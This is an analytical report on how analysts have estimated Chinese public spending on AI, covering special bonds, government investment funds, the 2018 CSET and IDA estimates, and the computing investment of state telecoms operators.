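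| Living quarters for a nuclear power base, Xiapu | County centre for state assets and finance | The same centre |

Knowing a project's department or builder doesn't help much in identifying spending on AI. A search for companies with "technology" in their names would miss the integrated circuit park, which a transport company is building. Projects more obviously connected to AI are often labelled differently, as "informatisation of municipal and public services". This label covers Fuzhou's sensor network, a road system for connected vehicles, and smart-city and smart-education projects in a rural county.

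National figures have the same weakness. By 曹's count, municipal and industrial park infrastructure was the largest field for new special bonds in the first half of 2026, accounting for 514 billion of 1.67 trillion yuan. "New infrastructure", the official term for digital networks, data centres and similar facilities, received 7.9 billion, or 0.5%. This is certainly too low a figure for all digital projects, since industrial parks contain some of them. But the 514 billion is a poor measure of technology spending because it also includes water pipes and fishing ports.

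An accurate bond label can become outdated when the money is moved to other projects. In August 2024 an expressway to Fuzhou's airport received 707 million yuan from a toll-road bond. The expressway later turned out to need far less, and Fujian divided the unspent 678 million yuan among 16 other projects, including seven for hospitals and clinics, two industrial parks, a student residence and the sensor network. The bond still has "toll road" in its name. Another 30 million yuan, from a bond sold in 2023 for a Covid hospital in Sanming, went to a chemical park. The finance department attributes all 127 transfers to changed circumstances and projects needing less money than expected.

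Transfers of this kind can make a count of technology spending too high or too low. The road system for connected vehicles lost 43.5 million yuan to a park for display manufacturers, and the flexible-electronics laboratory lost 15 million to the redevelopment of an old neighbourhood. A count based on the original project papers would have assigned both sums to the wrong projects.

The year a bond is sold is also a poor guide to when the money is spent. When Fujian drew up the list, Lianjiang's fishing base had still not used 59% of the money it received from a bond in September 2020, more than four years earlier. Planned bond funding can be an even less reliable guide to spending. The Shangjie park expected 800 million yuan from special bonds, but Hexin's figures show it had received only 316 million by early 2025, nearly five years after construction was due to begin.

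### How a government investment fund works

A government agency sets up an investment fund, announces a target size and pays in seed capital. The seed capital comes from taxes or land sales, so it passes through a budget. Most funds aim to raise 70% to 80% of their capital from other investors, according to Luong and colleagues. The funds are usually partnerships. A general partner, which may be a state company or a private fund manager, chooses the investments, while limited partners supply money and share in the gains and losses. To attract limited partners, the government may give up part of its return or agree to bear the first losses.

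The outside money, which Chinese documents call "social capital", is often state money, although many readers take the term to mean private capital. In 2018, the provincial government of Shandong found that the government and provincial state-owned enterprises had supplied 81% of the capital in four of its funds. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which supports chip makers and is known as the Big Fund, had no private investors in its first phase, according to a Chinese press report that Luong and colleagues translate. Its backers included the Ministry of Finance, a state bank, the state tobacco company and a state telecoms operator. Counting only the seed capital as public money therefore understates the total, while counting the whole fund overstates it if private investors took part.

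Shanghai's AI fund has both state and private backers. *上海国资* (2019), a newsletter of the city's state-asset regulator, lists two state-owned groups as the fund's founders, followed by two city funds, a district authority, several state industrial groups, an insurer and a private investment firm. The city made part of its contribution through other funds it had already set up.

Many government funds buy shares in smaller funds, which then buy shares in companies. In January 2026, three Shanghai funds selected 17 smaller ones to invest in, six of them for AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The three plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the smaller funds' combined 22.89 billion. Reports that give only the total make the city's own commitment look nearly five times as large as it is.

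Auditors in Shandong found that nearly 2 billion yuan of government investment fund money had gone into loans and financial products instead of shares. Other funds guaranteed their investors' returns or made loans that looked like share purchases. In those cases, a local government had in effect found another way to borrow, which the 2014 reforms were meant to stop.

### Announced, raised and invested

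Three different amounts circulate as the size of a fund: the target it announces, the money it raises and the money it invests.

Target sizes are the easiest figures to find. China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* reports that Tianjin announced the funds in 2018. The Shanghai newsletter also mentions 100 billion yuan, but as the eventual size of a whole "cluster" of funds. The target for the AI fund's first phase was 10 billion yuan. Neither announcement shows that anyone had paid in the money.

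At the start of 2020, China had 1,741 of these funds nationwide, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. These figures, which Luong and colleagues use, come from Zero2IPO, a private research firm. Its database covers investors and transactions with public records and is widely considered the most complete, according to *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. Still, estimates of the amount raised can differ by a factor of two depending on the database. For June 2019, Zero2IPO counted 4 trillion yuan raised by 1,686 funds, while ChinaVenture counted 2 trillion raised by 1,311, according to The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. The difference in the number of funds explains only part of this gap.

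Investment comes later still, because most funds plan to spend their capital over as long as ten years (Acharya and Arnold, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, 2019). The Big Fund invested about 20% of its capital a year, which Acharya and Arnold consider unusually fast. They apply that rate to other technology funds and estimate that those funds invested at most several billion dollars in AI in 2018. That year, the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment.

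Local rules are partly to blame. Many funds had to invest a fixed share of their money locally, commonly 70% at one time and later 40% to 50%. Luong and colleagues cite a market research firm's finding that many regions with few AI companies had set up AI funds. Some managers then chose companies that barely met the criteria. A fund with AI in its name may therefore hold idle cash or shares in firms with little connection to AI.

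Researchers have to trace the money through each layer of funds to find out what it bought. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a study by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues that traced investments by 1,863 government funds and 6,514 intermediate ones. They linked more than 90% of the investments to specific companies. The brief puts the total at $912 billion over a decade, with 23% going to AI-related firms, which would be about $210 billion.

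That share is hard to interpret. The brief refers to 1.4 million AI-related firms in one place and to just over 9,000 AI firms in another. The researchers found the 9,000 by searching business registrations for keywords, and a group of 1.4 million would have to include many ordinary technology companies. Money for an AI-related firm can also pay for sales staff or an unrelated product. The $210 billion is best read as investment in companies with some connection to AI.

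None of this tracing is possible from the budgets. A special bond is outside the headline deficit, but it stays in the government fund budget from the sale to the final repayment, often with a project name attached. For a government investment fund, the budget records the capital the government pays in but not the fund's investments, and the next entry may come only when the fund returns capital to the government. In the Shanghai example, the city's budget records the 4.71 billion yuan in whichever year the city paid into the three larger funds, and the remaining 18.2 billion need not pass through that budget.

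## 2018–2020: The first attempts to count public spending on AI

In May 2018 Tianjin announced its 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) of AI funds. Two months later Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, who headed intelligence on the US Air Force's staff, told a breakfast meeting in Washington that spending on AI systems in China had been about $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators soon treated the $70 billion as the Chinese government's budget for AI research. Two American research teams then tried to estimate the actual amount. One arrived at $2.0 to 8.4 billion for 2018, and the other found only $138 million that was even partly comparable with US figures.

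### What the $70 billion referred to

Jamieson spoke of "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She was most likely describing a market, since that phrase covers purchases by companies as well as by the state, with no mention of research. She had also just cited a Chinese goal of building a domestic industry worth $150 billion by 2030, and offered her estimates to put that number in perspective.

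But she also urged her listeners to compare the figures with American spending, and reporters did. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) compared them with the Pentagon's spending on AI, which it put at hundreds of millions of dollars in one place and, by implication, at about $2.4 billion in another. The Next Web (2018) compared them with US spending of "a couple billion". A year later, an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research and development. These articles were comparing a whole country's spending with part of a government's budget.

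Jamieson did not publish a method. Both of her numbers match earlier market forecasts unrelated to the Chinese government. The market research firm IDC (2017) had put worldwide spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence systems" at $12.0 billion in 2017 and forecast $57.6 billion in 2021. The investment bank Merrill Lynch had forecast a $70 billion market for AI-based analytics by 2020, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017). There is no evidence that Jamieson used either forecast, and the match may be a coincidence. Still, if IDC was even roughly right, China cannot have spent $12 billion in 2017, because that would have left nothing for other countries.

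In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) acknowledged that China published no total for government spending on AI but considered it "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". Allen pointed out that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan. If these were Tianjin and Shanghai, as the amounts suggest, the commitments were targets for investment funds, and Shanghai's fund began work in August 2019 with only a tenth of its target. Allen also gave no time period, so the estimate could be fair for several years of promises but far too high for one year of spending.

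In November 2019, a panel commissioned by the US government and led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, reported that China was investing more in AI than the United States. The first detailed estimate of Chinese public spending appeared a month later, and the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* said the estimate could weaken the case for a larger US budget.

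### The CSET estimate

Acharya and Arnold produced that estimate at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They started with the money that China's Ministry of Finance reported as spent in 2018, rather than with announcements. They then estimated how much of it went to AI, using programmes that published project descriptions.

Central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology that year. This category covers more than research, so Acharya and Arnold counted only three of its items: 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, about 175.8 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for "technical research and development", which they took to mean experimental development. These totaled 436.7 billion yuan, or $63.3 billion. They excluded administration, social science, popular science, exchanges and 34.2 billion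 yuan of "technological conditions and services".

The ministry's categories don't exactly match international definitions of research, and Hong (2016) called China's figures for public research spending a "guesstimation" at best. But for 2017, the same three items came to 396 billion yuan, while the National Bureau of Statistics counted 349 billion yuan of government money for research. The gap of 47 billion yuan is small compared with the estimate's other uncertainties.

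Acharya and Arnold estimated the AI share of basic research from grants by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the total. In the foundation's own breakdown of its main programme, AI accounted for 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. They therefore applied a share of 1% to 3% to all public spending on basic research, which gave an estimate of 650 million to 2 billion yuan.

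The other 371.8 billion yuan, for applied research and experimental development, was harder to divide. Here they used the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the central government invites proposals for solving practical problems. They collected 40 calls for proposals, issued between October 2018 and August 2019, which described 594 sub-projects and offered 13.6 billion yuan. They then counted the AI projects under two rules:

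- The generous rule accepted any sub-project with a word such as "smart", "intelligent", "robot" or "autonomous" in its own description or in that of its parent programme. It found 85.
- The strict rule accepted only sub-projects that mentioned AI or intelligent systems explicitly, or named an AI method. It found 22.

The calls gave a budget for each programme but not for each sub-project. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all sub-projects in a programme received equal amounts, which put the AI share of the money at 13% under the generous rule and 3% under the strict one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because many of the extra matches were robots or "smart" infrastructure, where most of the money probably went on hardware. Between 3% and 10% of 371.8 billion yuan is 11 to 37 billion yuan. The key programmes account for about 95% of the total civilian estimate of 11.7 to 39 billion yuan.

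### The undisclosed remainder

China does not publish its defence research budget, so Acharya and Arnold estimated it by subtraction. The ministry's listed science and technology items added up to 523.9 billion yuan, out of a total of 832.7 billion. The undisclosed remainder was 308.8 billion yuan, or 37% of the category.

They took the idea of treating such a remainder as military from Sun and Cao's *Demystifying central government R&D spending in China* (2014), an article in Science. The Chinese government had recently begun to require central agencies to publish annual accounts, according to *China's reform of R&D budget management doesn't go far enough, research shows* (2014), a University of Nottingham press release. Sun and Cao used these accounts to work out which agencies spent the central government's research money. For 2011, they attributed 105.9 billion yuan of undisclosed central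 spending on science and technology to defence agencies and estimated that 60.9 billion yuan of it (57.5%) was research and development. They later extended their data to 2020 in *Funding* (2023), a book chapter.

Some of the remainder is probably military. China's official defence budget leaves out part of its military research, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, so the money for that research must come from elsewhere. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also lists the ministry's science and technology figures among its sources for estimating Chinese military spending.

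But the remainder is probably not all military. Instrument Business Outlook, a trade publication, reports that 45% of central research funding in 2011 had no published explanation, and that the share was over 70% for basic research. Armed forces usually spend far more on developing weapons than on basic science, so some of this money was probably civilian. The remainder could also include miscellaneous spending that isn't secret. Shanghai's science budget has a heading for "other" spending, and if the ministry omits such spending from its published items, subtraction will leave it in the remainder.

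Acharya and Arnold considered it highly unlikely that all 308.8 billion yuan was military, but used the full amount to get an upper limit. They rounded Sun and Cao's 57.5% to 60% and calculated that China might have spent up to 185 billion yuan on defence research. They had no evidence that the armed forces favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did, so they assumed an AI share of 1% to 10%.

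| Type of research | Spending in 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied and experimental | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence, if the whole remainder was military | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total is equivalent to $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Even the low end counts the whole remainder as military, so it isn't a true minimum, but leaving out defence would lower it only to 11.7 billion yuan.

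The high end depends much more on the remainder. Sun and Cao had studied only central spending, but Acharya and Arnold also included local spending, which makes up most of the 308.8 billion yuan. They divide the remainder into 88 billion of central and 300 billion of local spending, which adds up to 388 billion, so at least one of their figures is wrong. Whichever figure is wrong, local governments account for more than 70% of the remainder. Acharya and Arnold included local money partly because the undisclosed central amount, 88 billion yuan, was lower than Sun and Cao's figure for 2011, and they doubted that military research had shrunk. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the ministry could have begun to itemise more of its spending. Counting only the 88 billion yuan would reduce the upper limit for defence AI from 19 billion to about 5 billion yuan, and for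 all AI research to about $6.4 billion.

Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in their exact totals and asked readers to treat them only as orders of magnitude. They were much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. The public research that the ministry itemised in 2018 totalled $63 billion, less than the $70 billion in Jamieson's forecast. AI would have had to account for nearly a third of that research to reach even $20 billion, while China was also funding work on aircraft, energy, medicine and many other fields. Hiding such a sum in the research figures would have required massive underreporting, and officials had a reason to overstate research spending instead, because the central government was pressing for more of it.

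Claims of a large Chinese lead continued anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI later warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States.

### A separate figure for investment funds

Acharya and Arnold kept government investment funds out of their total, because companies need not spend a fund's money on research. They made a separate estimate from a list of 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other advanced technology:

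1. The funds had a combined target of $628 billion.
2. Chinese government funds as a whole had raised at most a third of their targets, so these 48 probably had no more than $209 billion.
3. If they matched the Big Fund's unusually fast rate of 20% a year, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018.
4. If 5% to 20% of that went to AI, the amount was between $2 and 8 billion.

Nearly every step errs on the high side. For example, the AI share is about twice the share Acharya and Arnold used for research. They suspected the true figure was below $8 billion.

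Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, used total investment in Chinese AI companies as an upper limit on the government funds' share. Commercial databases suggested that investors of all kinds had put in about $6 billion in 2018, which would rule out the top of the CSET range. However, data on venture capital may miss the shares that state funds buy in large, established companies. The later study by Martin Beraja and colleagues implies a much higher average of about $21 billion a year, but for a wider group of companies.

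### The IDA study

Colvin and colleagues worked at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit organisation that advises the US government. They tried to identify any Chinese spending that analysts could fairly compare with the US government's published figure for non-defence AI research, rather than estimate a Chinese total. To qualify, the money had to come from the central government, pay mainly for AI, pay mainly for research, and be likely to reach its recipients, which ruled out announced targets.

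The estimate of China's spending used the same definition of AI as the US figure. American agencies sort their computing research into 11 categories and put each project in the one that fits it best. A robot with machine vision belongs under robotics, and an AI system that protects a network belongs under cybersecurity. A project counts as AI only if no other category fits it better.

Three programmes had usable data. At the natural science foundation, Colvin and colleagues examined awards covering about 70% of direct research funding and selected five subject codes, including machine learning and natural language processing, which had received 210 million yuan ($32 million). For the key programmes, they gathered award announcements for 1,216 projects worth 22 billion yuan. A keyword search found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions they classified only 11 as AI, worth 162 million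 yuan ($24 million). Many of the others contained the words "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with it.

The remaining $82 million came from a national "megaproject" for AI, launched in 2018 with a budget of 870 million yuan. Its guide listed 16 research tasks, ten of which Colvin and colleagues considered to be AI. Because the government had not published the budget for each task or the size of each award, they assumed that every task received the same amount. The megaproject makes up almost 60% of their $138 million total, and its budget covers several years, so the total does not represent spending in 2018 alone.

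They called it a lower bound and declined to scale it up. Only the natural science foundation and the key programmes published enough to analyse in full, and they accounted for about 10% of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on non-defence research. Both teams had also chosen programmes they knew funded AI, so AI's share of the rest of the research budget might well be lower. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could make a credible estimate of the national total from public data.

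### Why the results differed

Most of the gap between $138 million and several billion arises because Acharya and Arnold extrapolated the shares they found to the whole national research budget, and Colvin and colleagues did not. When Colvin and colleagues compared the two studies programme by programme, the gap was much smaller.

| Programme | IDA: spending on AI | IDA: share | CSET: spending on AI | CSET: share |
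|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science foundation | $32 million | 1.0% | $18–54 million | 1.1–3.2% |
| Key programmes | $24 million | 0.7% | $62–267 million | 3–13% |
| AI megaproject | $82 million | – | $131 million | – |
| Total | $138 million | | $211–452 million | |

The two teams nearly agree on the foundation but disagree on the key programmes, mostly because they define AI differently. Colvin and colleagues accepted 11 projects as AI and placed another 33, worth 610 million yuan, in neighbouring categories such as data analysis, networked devices and robotics. Adding those 33 raises the share from 0.7% to 3.5%, which is within CSET's range. For example, one team labels a project to build a smart transport network "AI" and the other labels it "networked physical systems", and both labels are reasonable.

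CSET's keyword rules had another weakness. The strict rule listed many methods, from neural networks to reinforcement learning, but none of these terms matched anything because the short descriptions in the calls did not specify techniques. The matches came from more general wording, such as "intelligent" combined with "system" or "control", which officials could apply to almost any modern equipment. Colvin and colleagues had a better basis for classifying projects because they read each project's goals, but they also had to use their own judgement about projects that fell between two categories.

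Colvin and colleagues also sampled about 60% more money in the key programmes than Acharya and Arnold did, and used awards from the 2018 round rather than calls for proposals that ran well into 2019. Those calls totalled 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4% of the 371.8 billion to which Acharya and Arnold applied the result, so the extrapolation magnified any error in the sample. If they had used IDA's share of 0.7%, the low end of their civilian estimate would have fallen from $1.7 billion to about $0.5 billion. Colvin and colleagues would not have accepted even that calculation, because it still assumes that the key programmes are typical.

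The American definition almost certainly understates total spending on AI research. The US government's request for 2020 included $654 million in the AI category and $319 million for AI work in other categories, so the narrow count missed about a third of the total. The CSET estimate is more useful for judging the rough scale of Chinese spending in 2018, although its decimals are unreliable. The IDA figure is safer for a direct comparison with the US budget.

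### Assumptions that computing centres have overtaken

Both teams looked for AI spending in research grants, but by 2026 the largest costs were in computing centres. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) reports that in January 2025 Chinese officials projected investment of around 2 trillion yuan in data infrastructure over five years. That is 400 billion yuan a year, about seven times CSET's highest figure for all public AI research in 2018, and Trivium China considers even this small. The projection covers all investment, not only government money, so it cannot directly replace the old estimates. But it shows that updating the CSET calculation with new budget figures would miss most of the relevant spending.

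The definitions used in the first counts of public AI spending would exclude much of it. Acharya and Arnold counted only three research items in the general public budget, which would leave out a computing centre recorded under industry or paid for with a special bond. The American categories used by Colvin and colleagues put large computing systems under a separate heading from AI. That was sensible when researchers ran many AI experiments on ordinary equipment, but it makes little sense for a data centre built mainly to train AI models.

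CSET's assumption that every sub-project in a programme costs the same is also out of date. In 2018 it was a tolerable way to fill a gap in the data, but today one project may need thousands of chips and another only a few researchers' salaries, so the number of projects is a poor measure of spending. The AI shares were already changing in 2018, as the foundation's AI grants had roughly doubled since 2014. The search terms included two older techniques, support vector machines and random forests, but not large language models.

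Colvin and colleagues treated state-owned enterprises as businesses because they saw no workable way to decide how much of a company's spending the government had directed. That choice had little effect on a study of research grants, but it matters far more when state-owned telecoms operators build computing centres. The debate has also moved towards company spending in general. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, for example, asks why Chinese technology companies invest a tenth as much in equipment and buildings as their American competitors.

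CSET's best argument against the $70 billion figure is also much weaker now. Total public research spending was a plausible upper limit on spending for AI research in 2018, but it doesn't limit what LGFVs spend on computing centres built with bank loans.

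## 2020–2025: Analysts turn from budgets to company accounts

State-owned enterprises build large computing centres and pay for them mainly with money from their customers, so the cost need not appear in any government budget. The first counts of AI spending would have missed these centres. In the 2020s, analysts measuring state support for technology relied increasingly on company accounts. Listed companies must publish their investments, debts and subsidies, but they prepare these figures for shareholders, who have little need for a separate AI total.

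### The public duties of three telecoms operators

The central government controls China's three big telecoms operators: China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Each operates through a listed company that sells services and pays dividends to outside shareholders. The operators also carry out national policy. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* begins with the company's responsibilities for strengthening China in cyberspace, science and technology and for protecting information security. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2025* links the location of its data centres to a national scheme for computing hubs in eight regions.

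An operator that takes on such a task buys the equipment and constructs the buildings itself. Its accounts record the cost as capital expenditure, then spread it over the years the equipment is in use. A government budget includes the project only if the state contributes a subsidy or new capital. China Mobile invested 150.9 billion yuan in 2025, while its operations brought in 232.9 billion in cash, and it planned to pay for most of its 2026 investment from operating cash as well. An LGFV usually has to borrow to build, so its debts provide a record of the spending, but China Mobile had less than 10 billion yuan of bank and other borrowings at the end of 2025, against total assets of 2.1 trillion.

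All three operators are cutting their total investment while spending more on computing:

| Billion yuan | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | 150.9 | 80.4 | 54.2 |
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | 136.6 | 73 | about 50 |
| Planned for computing, 2026 | 37.8 | about 26 | at least 17.5 |
| Computing share of the 2026 plan | 28% | 35% | over 35% |
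| Capital expenditure, first half of 2026 | about 61 | 32.4 | 24.1 |

China Mobile's computing figure comes from Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*, and China Unicom's comes from the company. The 35% for China Telecom is less reliable because it comes from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). The same summary gives a 26% rise in computing investment, which is consistent with Ning's report that computing made up about a quarter of the company's capital expenditure in 2025. China Mobile's figure for the first half of 2026 is its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow.

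Together, the operators planned to invest about 81 billion yuan in computing in 2026, or 31% of their capital expenditure. Adding their figures does not double-count spending, because each company counts only what it buys. The total is well above CSET's highest estimate of all public spending on AI research in 2018. At least one operator was keeping to its plan. China Unicom (2026) reported investing about 8.9 billion yuan in computing in the first half of the year, up more than 80% and equal to 37% of its total investment.

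Not all of this money pays for AI. The operators also run ordinary cloud services, including online storage for households, and their figures do not separate AI chips from other servers. But the 81 billion yuan leaves out 8.9 billion yuan that China Mobile planned to invest in "smart networks", which Ning lists separately. It also leaves out research, on which China Telecom spent 15.6 billion yuan across all fields in 2025. The operators' spending on AI could therefore be higher or lower than the total.

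Searching the accounts for the label "AI" would make the problem worse, because companies define AI revenue differently. China Mobile reported 90.8 billion yuan of revenue from "AI services" in 2025, over seven times the 12.3 billion that China Telecom reported as "intelligent revenue". But China Mobile's category includes e-commerce and a culture business that sells video, music and games, while China Telecom counted only AI and computing services for AI. In 2026 China Telecom introduced a broader category, "Intelligence Business", which also covers platforms and data, and reported 31.1 billion yuan for six months.

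It is also hard to say how much of the investment serves a public purpose. According to China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), customers were using 94% of its AI computing capacity, and revenue from it had nearly doubled in a year, so a private company might well have built the same centres. The state may instead influence the prices. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* cites research showing that governments routinely ask state-owned companies to supply firms in key sectors at below-market prices. An operator that rented chips cheaply to a favoured AI company would report less revenue, and no subsidy would appear anywhere. China Telecom already gives students free computing power through a university AI competition, though this is presumably a small expense.

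### What consolidated accounts leave out

A listed company's consolidated accounts add its spending to that of the subsidiaries it controls and cancel out payments between them. This prevents double counting but hides how much each business spends. In 2025 China Mobile founded a company for its Jiutian AI models, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary brought in outside investors for the first time. Each group's accounts combine its AI company's spending with that of its phone network.

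Accounting rules require companies to report separately on parts of the business that their top managers review separately. China Mobile's *2025 Annual Results* treat the whole group as one such part, on the grounds that it works only in telecoms and information. As a result, China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) give a single sum of 59.2 billion yuan for the property, plant and equipment the company acquired in the first half of the year, including phone masts, cables, buildings and AI chips. These accounts have no matching line for the 37.8 billion yuan planned for computing, so readers cannot use them to check whether the company spent it.

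A listed company's consolidated accounts also include its subsidiaries but not its owner or the owner's other businesses. China Mobile Limited, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, is ultimately owned by China Mobile Communications Group, an unlisted company in mainland China. If the group built a computing centre through one of its other businesses, the cost would not appear in China Mobile Limited's capital expenditure.

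News reports often blur this distinction. Ning attributes the operators' investment figures to the parent groups, although the numbers match those of the listed companies. Ning also puts China Unicom's 2025 net profit at 9.12 billion yuan, while China Unicom reported 20.8 billion. The two profit figures most likely belong to different listed companies in the same group, one of which owns only part of the other. Analysts have to establish which company a figure belongs to before comparing it with others.

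Another gap is spending by companies that an operator influences but does not control. China Mobile had 214 billion yuan invested in such companies at the end of 2025. Its accounts include its share of their profits but none of their spending on equipment.

The operators also rent computing capacity, and the rent is missing from the computing investment in the table because it counts as an operating cost or a lease. In June 2026 China Telecom had 118.8 exaflops of AI capacity that it "owned and accessed", but only 70.8 of its own (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). China Mobile's 112.7 exaflops also include rented capacity, but its interim results do not give the rented share. Adding up the operators' capacity could count a centre twice if two operators had access to it.

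Finally, the operators buy shares in AI companies. China Telecom has invested, directly and through funds, in the AI chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX and the robot maker Unitree. One class of long-term financial assets on its balance sheet grew from 0.9 billion to 20.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The increase could include some of these stakes, but it could also be mostly ordinary financial products, and the balance sheet does not separate the two.

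### Estimates of support for all industries

Other analysts started from the support that companies receive. In May 2022, *Red Ink*, by DiPippo, Mazzocco and colleagues at CSIS, estimated what China spends on industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. The US State Department paid for the study, which compared China with Brazil, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

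The study estimated the yearly value of each form of support and added the results. The main forms were direct subsidies, tax breaks for research, other tax breaks, government money for company research, cheap credit for state-owned enterprises, and state investment funds. Several of these involve no payment that a budget could record. For example, if a state-owned company borrows 100 billion yuan at 4% when a similar private company would have to pay 5%, the support is worth the 1 billion yuan it saves each year. The study used similar reasoning for state-owned enterprises that pay private suppliers late, since a late payment is in effect an interest-free loan. A Hinrich Foundation reading guide puts the value of this advantage at 38 billion yuan in 2019, or 0.04% of GDP.

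CSIS's *Red Ink* estimated the total for 2019 to be at least 1.73% of GDP, or more than $248 billion, slightly more than SIPRI's estimate of Chinese defence spending that year. The United States came second with about $84 billion, or 0.39% of its GDP. The estimate for China is a minimum because the team chose cautious assumptions wherever the data were poor. It acknowledged that other assumptions about cheap credit, investment funds, late payments and subsidies to unlisted private firms would all give a higher total.

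Scott Kennedy, one of the team, soon revised the estimate by loosening some assumptions and adding further forms of support, such as government purchasing. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, gives the revised figure as 4.9% of GDP, nearly three times the original. Most of the increase came from financial tools, according to The Wire China's *Big Spender* (2022), which lists investment funds, cheap loans to state-owned enterprises and permission to repay those loans late.

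The two figures describe the same economy, so the gap between them is a fair measure of how much the estimates depend on judgement. Analysts cannot observe the interest rate that a state-owned enterprise would pay without state backing, so they have to choose a comparison, and even a small change in that rate matters when companies owe trillions of yuan. For investment funds, they have to choose whether to count the money announced, raised or invested. The 1.73% figure is better evidence that China spends far more than other countries, because its cautious assumptions tend to understate China's spending. The 4.9% figure may well be closer to the full cost, but it depends more on what Kennedy chose to include.

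An IMF working paper from August 2025 relied more directly on company accounts. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, used the financial reports of listed firms and China's land registry to value four kinds of support for favoured sectors:

- cash subsidies, which companies receive from governments;
- tax benefits, which reduce what they owe;
- subsidised credit, which lowers their interest payments;
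- subsidised land, which they get for less than it would otherwise cost.

The combined cost was about 4% of GDP a year, counting both private and state-owned firms. Kennedy reports a range of 4.0% to 5.5% for 2011 to 2023. Tax benefits, which do not appear as spending in a budget, made up a growing share of the total. Garcia-Macia and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate that industrial policy had lowered China's productivity by about 1.2% by directing money and workers to less productive uses.

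China Mobile's accounts show that some of its subsidiaries can deduct certain research costs from their taxable profit twice. If one of them spends 100 million yuan on such research, it deducts 200 million. At the standard tax rate of 25%, the extra deduction cuts its tax by 25 million yuan, but no budget lists a payment to China Mobile.

The main weakness of the IMF estimate is that it relies on listed companies, and most Chinese companies are not listed. Listed firms tend to be larger and may get more support or different kinds of support, so applying their figures to a whole sector can introduce errors. The land registry avoids this problem for land because it also covers sales to unlisted firms.

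The IMF's 4% and Kennedy's 4.9% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either figure. Kennedy's includes investment funds and government purchasing, which are not among the IMF's four categories and would have raised its total. Both estimates put support well above the cautious 1.73%, but they don't show whether the right figure is closer to 4% or to 6%.

### Tracing shareholdings in chip-equipment firms

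Subsidy totals can miss a large part of state support when governments prefer to buy shares. In *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts*, Ebrahimi measured both subsidies and state share purchases for companies that make semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines used in chip factories. An earlier OECD study had covered 21 listed chip companies, only two of them Chinese, and Ebrahimi wanted to include unlisted firms too.

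The study's analysis of share purchases covered 22 companies. For listed companies, Ebrahimi used data from the data company Wind on the ten largest shareholders in each quarter to calculate how their holdings had changed. A company raises no money when one investor buys its existing shares from another, so Ebrahimi also calculated how many new shares each company had issued. For unlisted companies, Ebrahimi used press reports of investment rounds. Ebrahimi sorted the investors into three groups: the central government's Big Fund, state-owned enterprises including banks, and private investors.

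| Billion dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchases by all investors | 6.27 | 1.57 | 2.86 |
| Share purchases by the Big Fund and state-owned enterprises | 3.26 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Grants and tax credits | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Over the three years, the state put $5.9 billion into these companies by buying shares and $1.7 billion through grants and tax credits. A study that counted only subsidies would have missed more than three-quarters of the support. State-owned enterprises, rather than the central fund, supplied 80% of the state's share of investment in 2021 and 82% in 2022.

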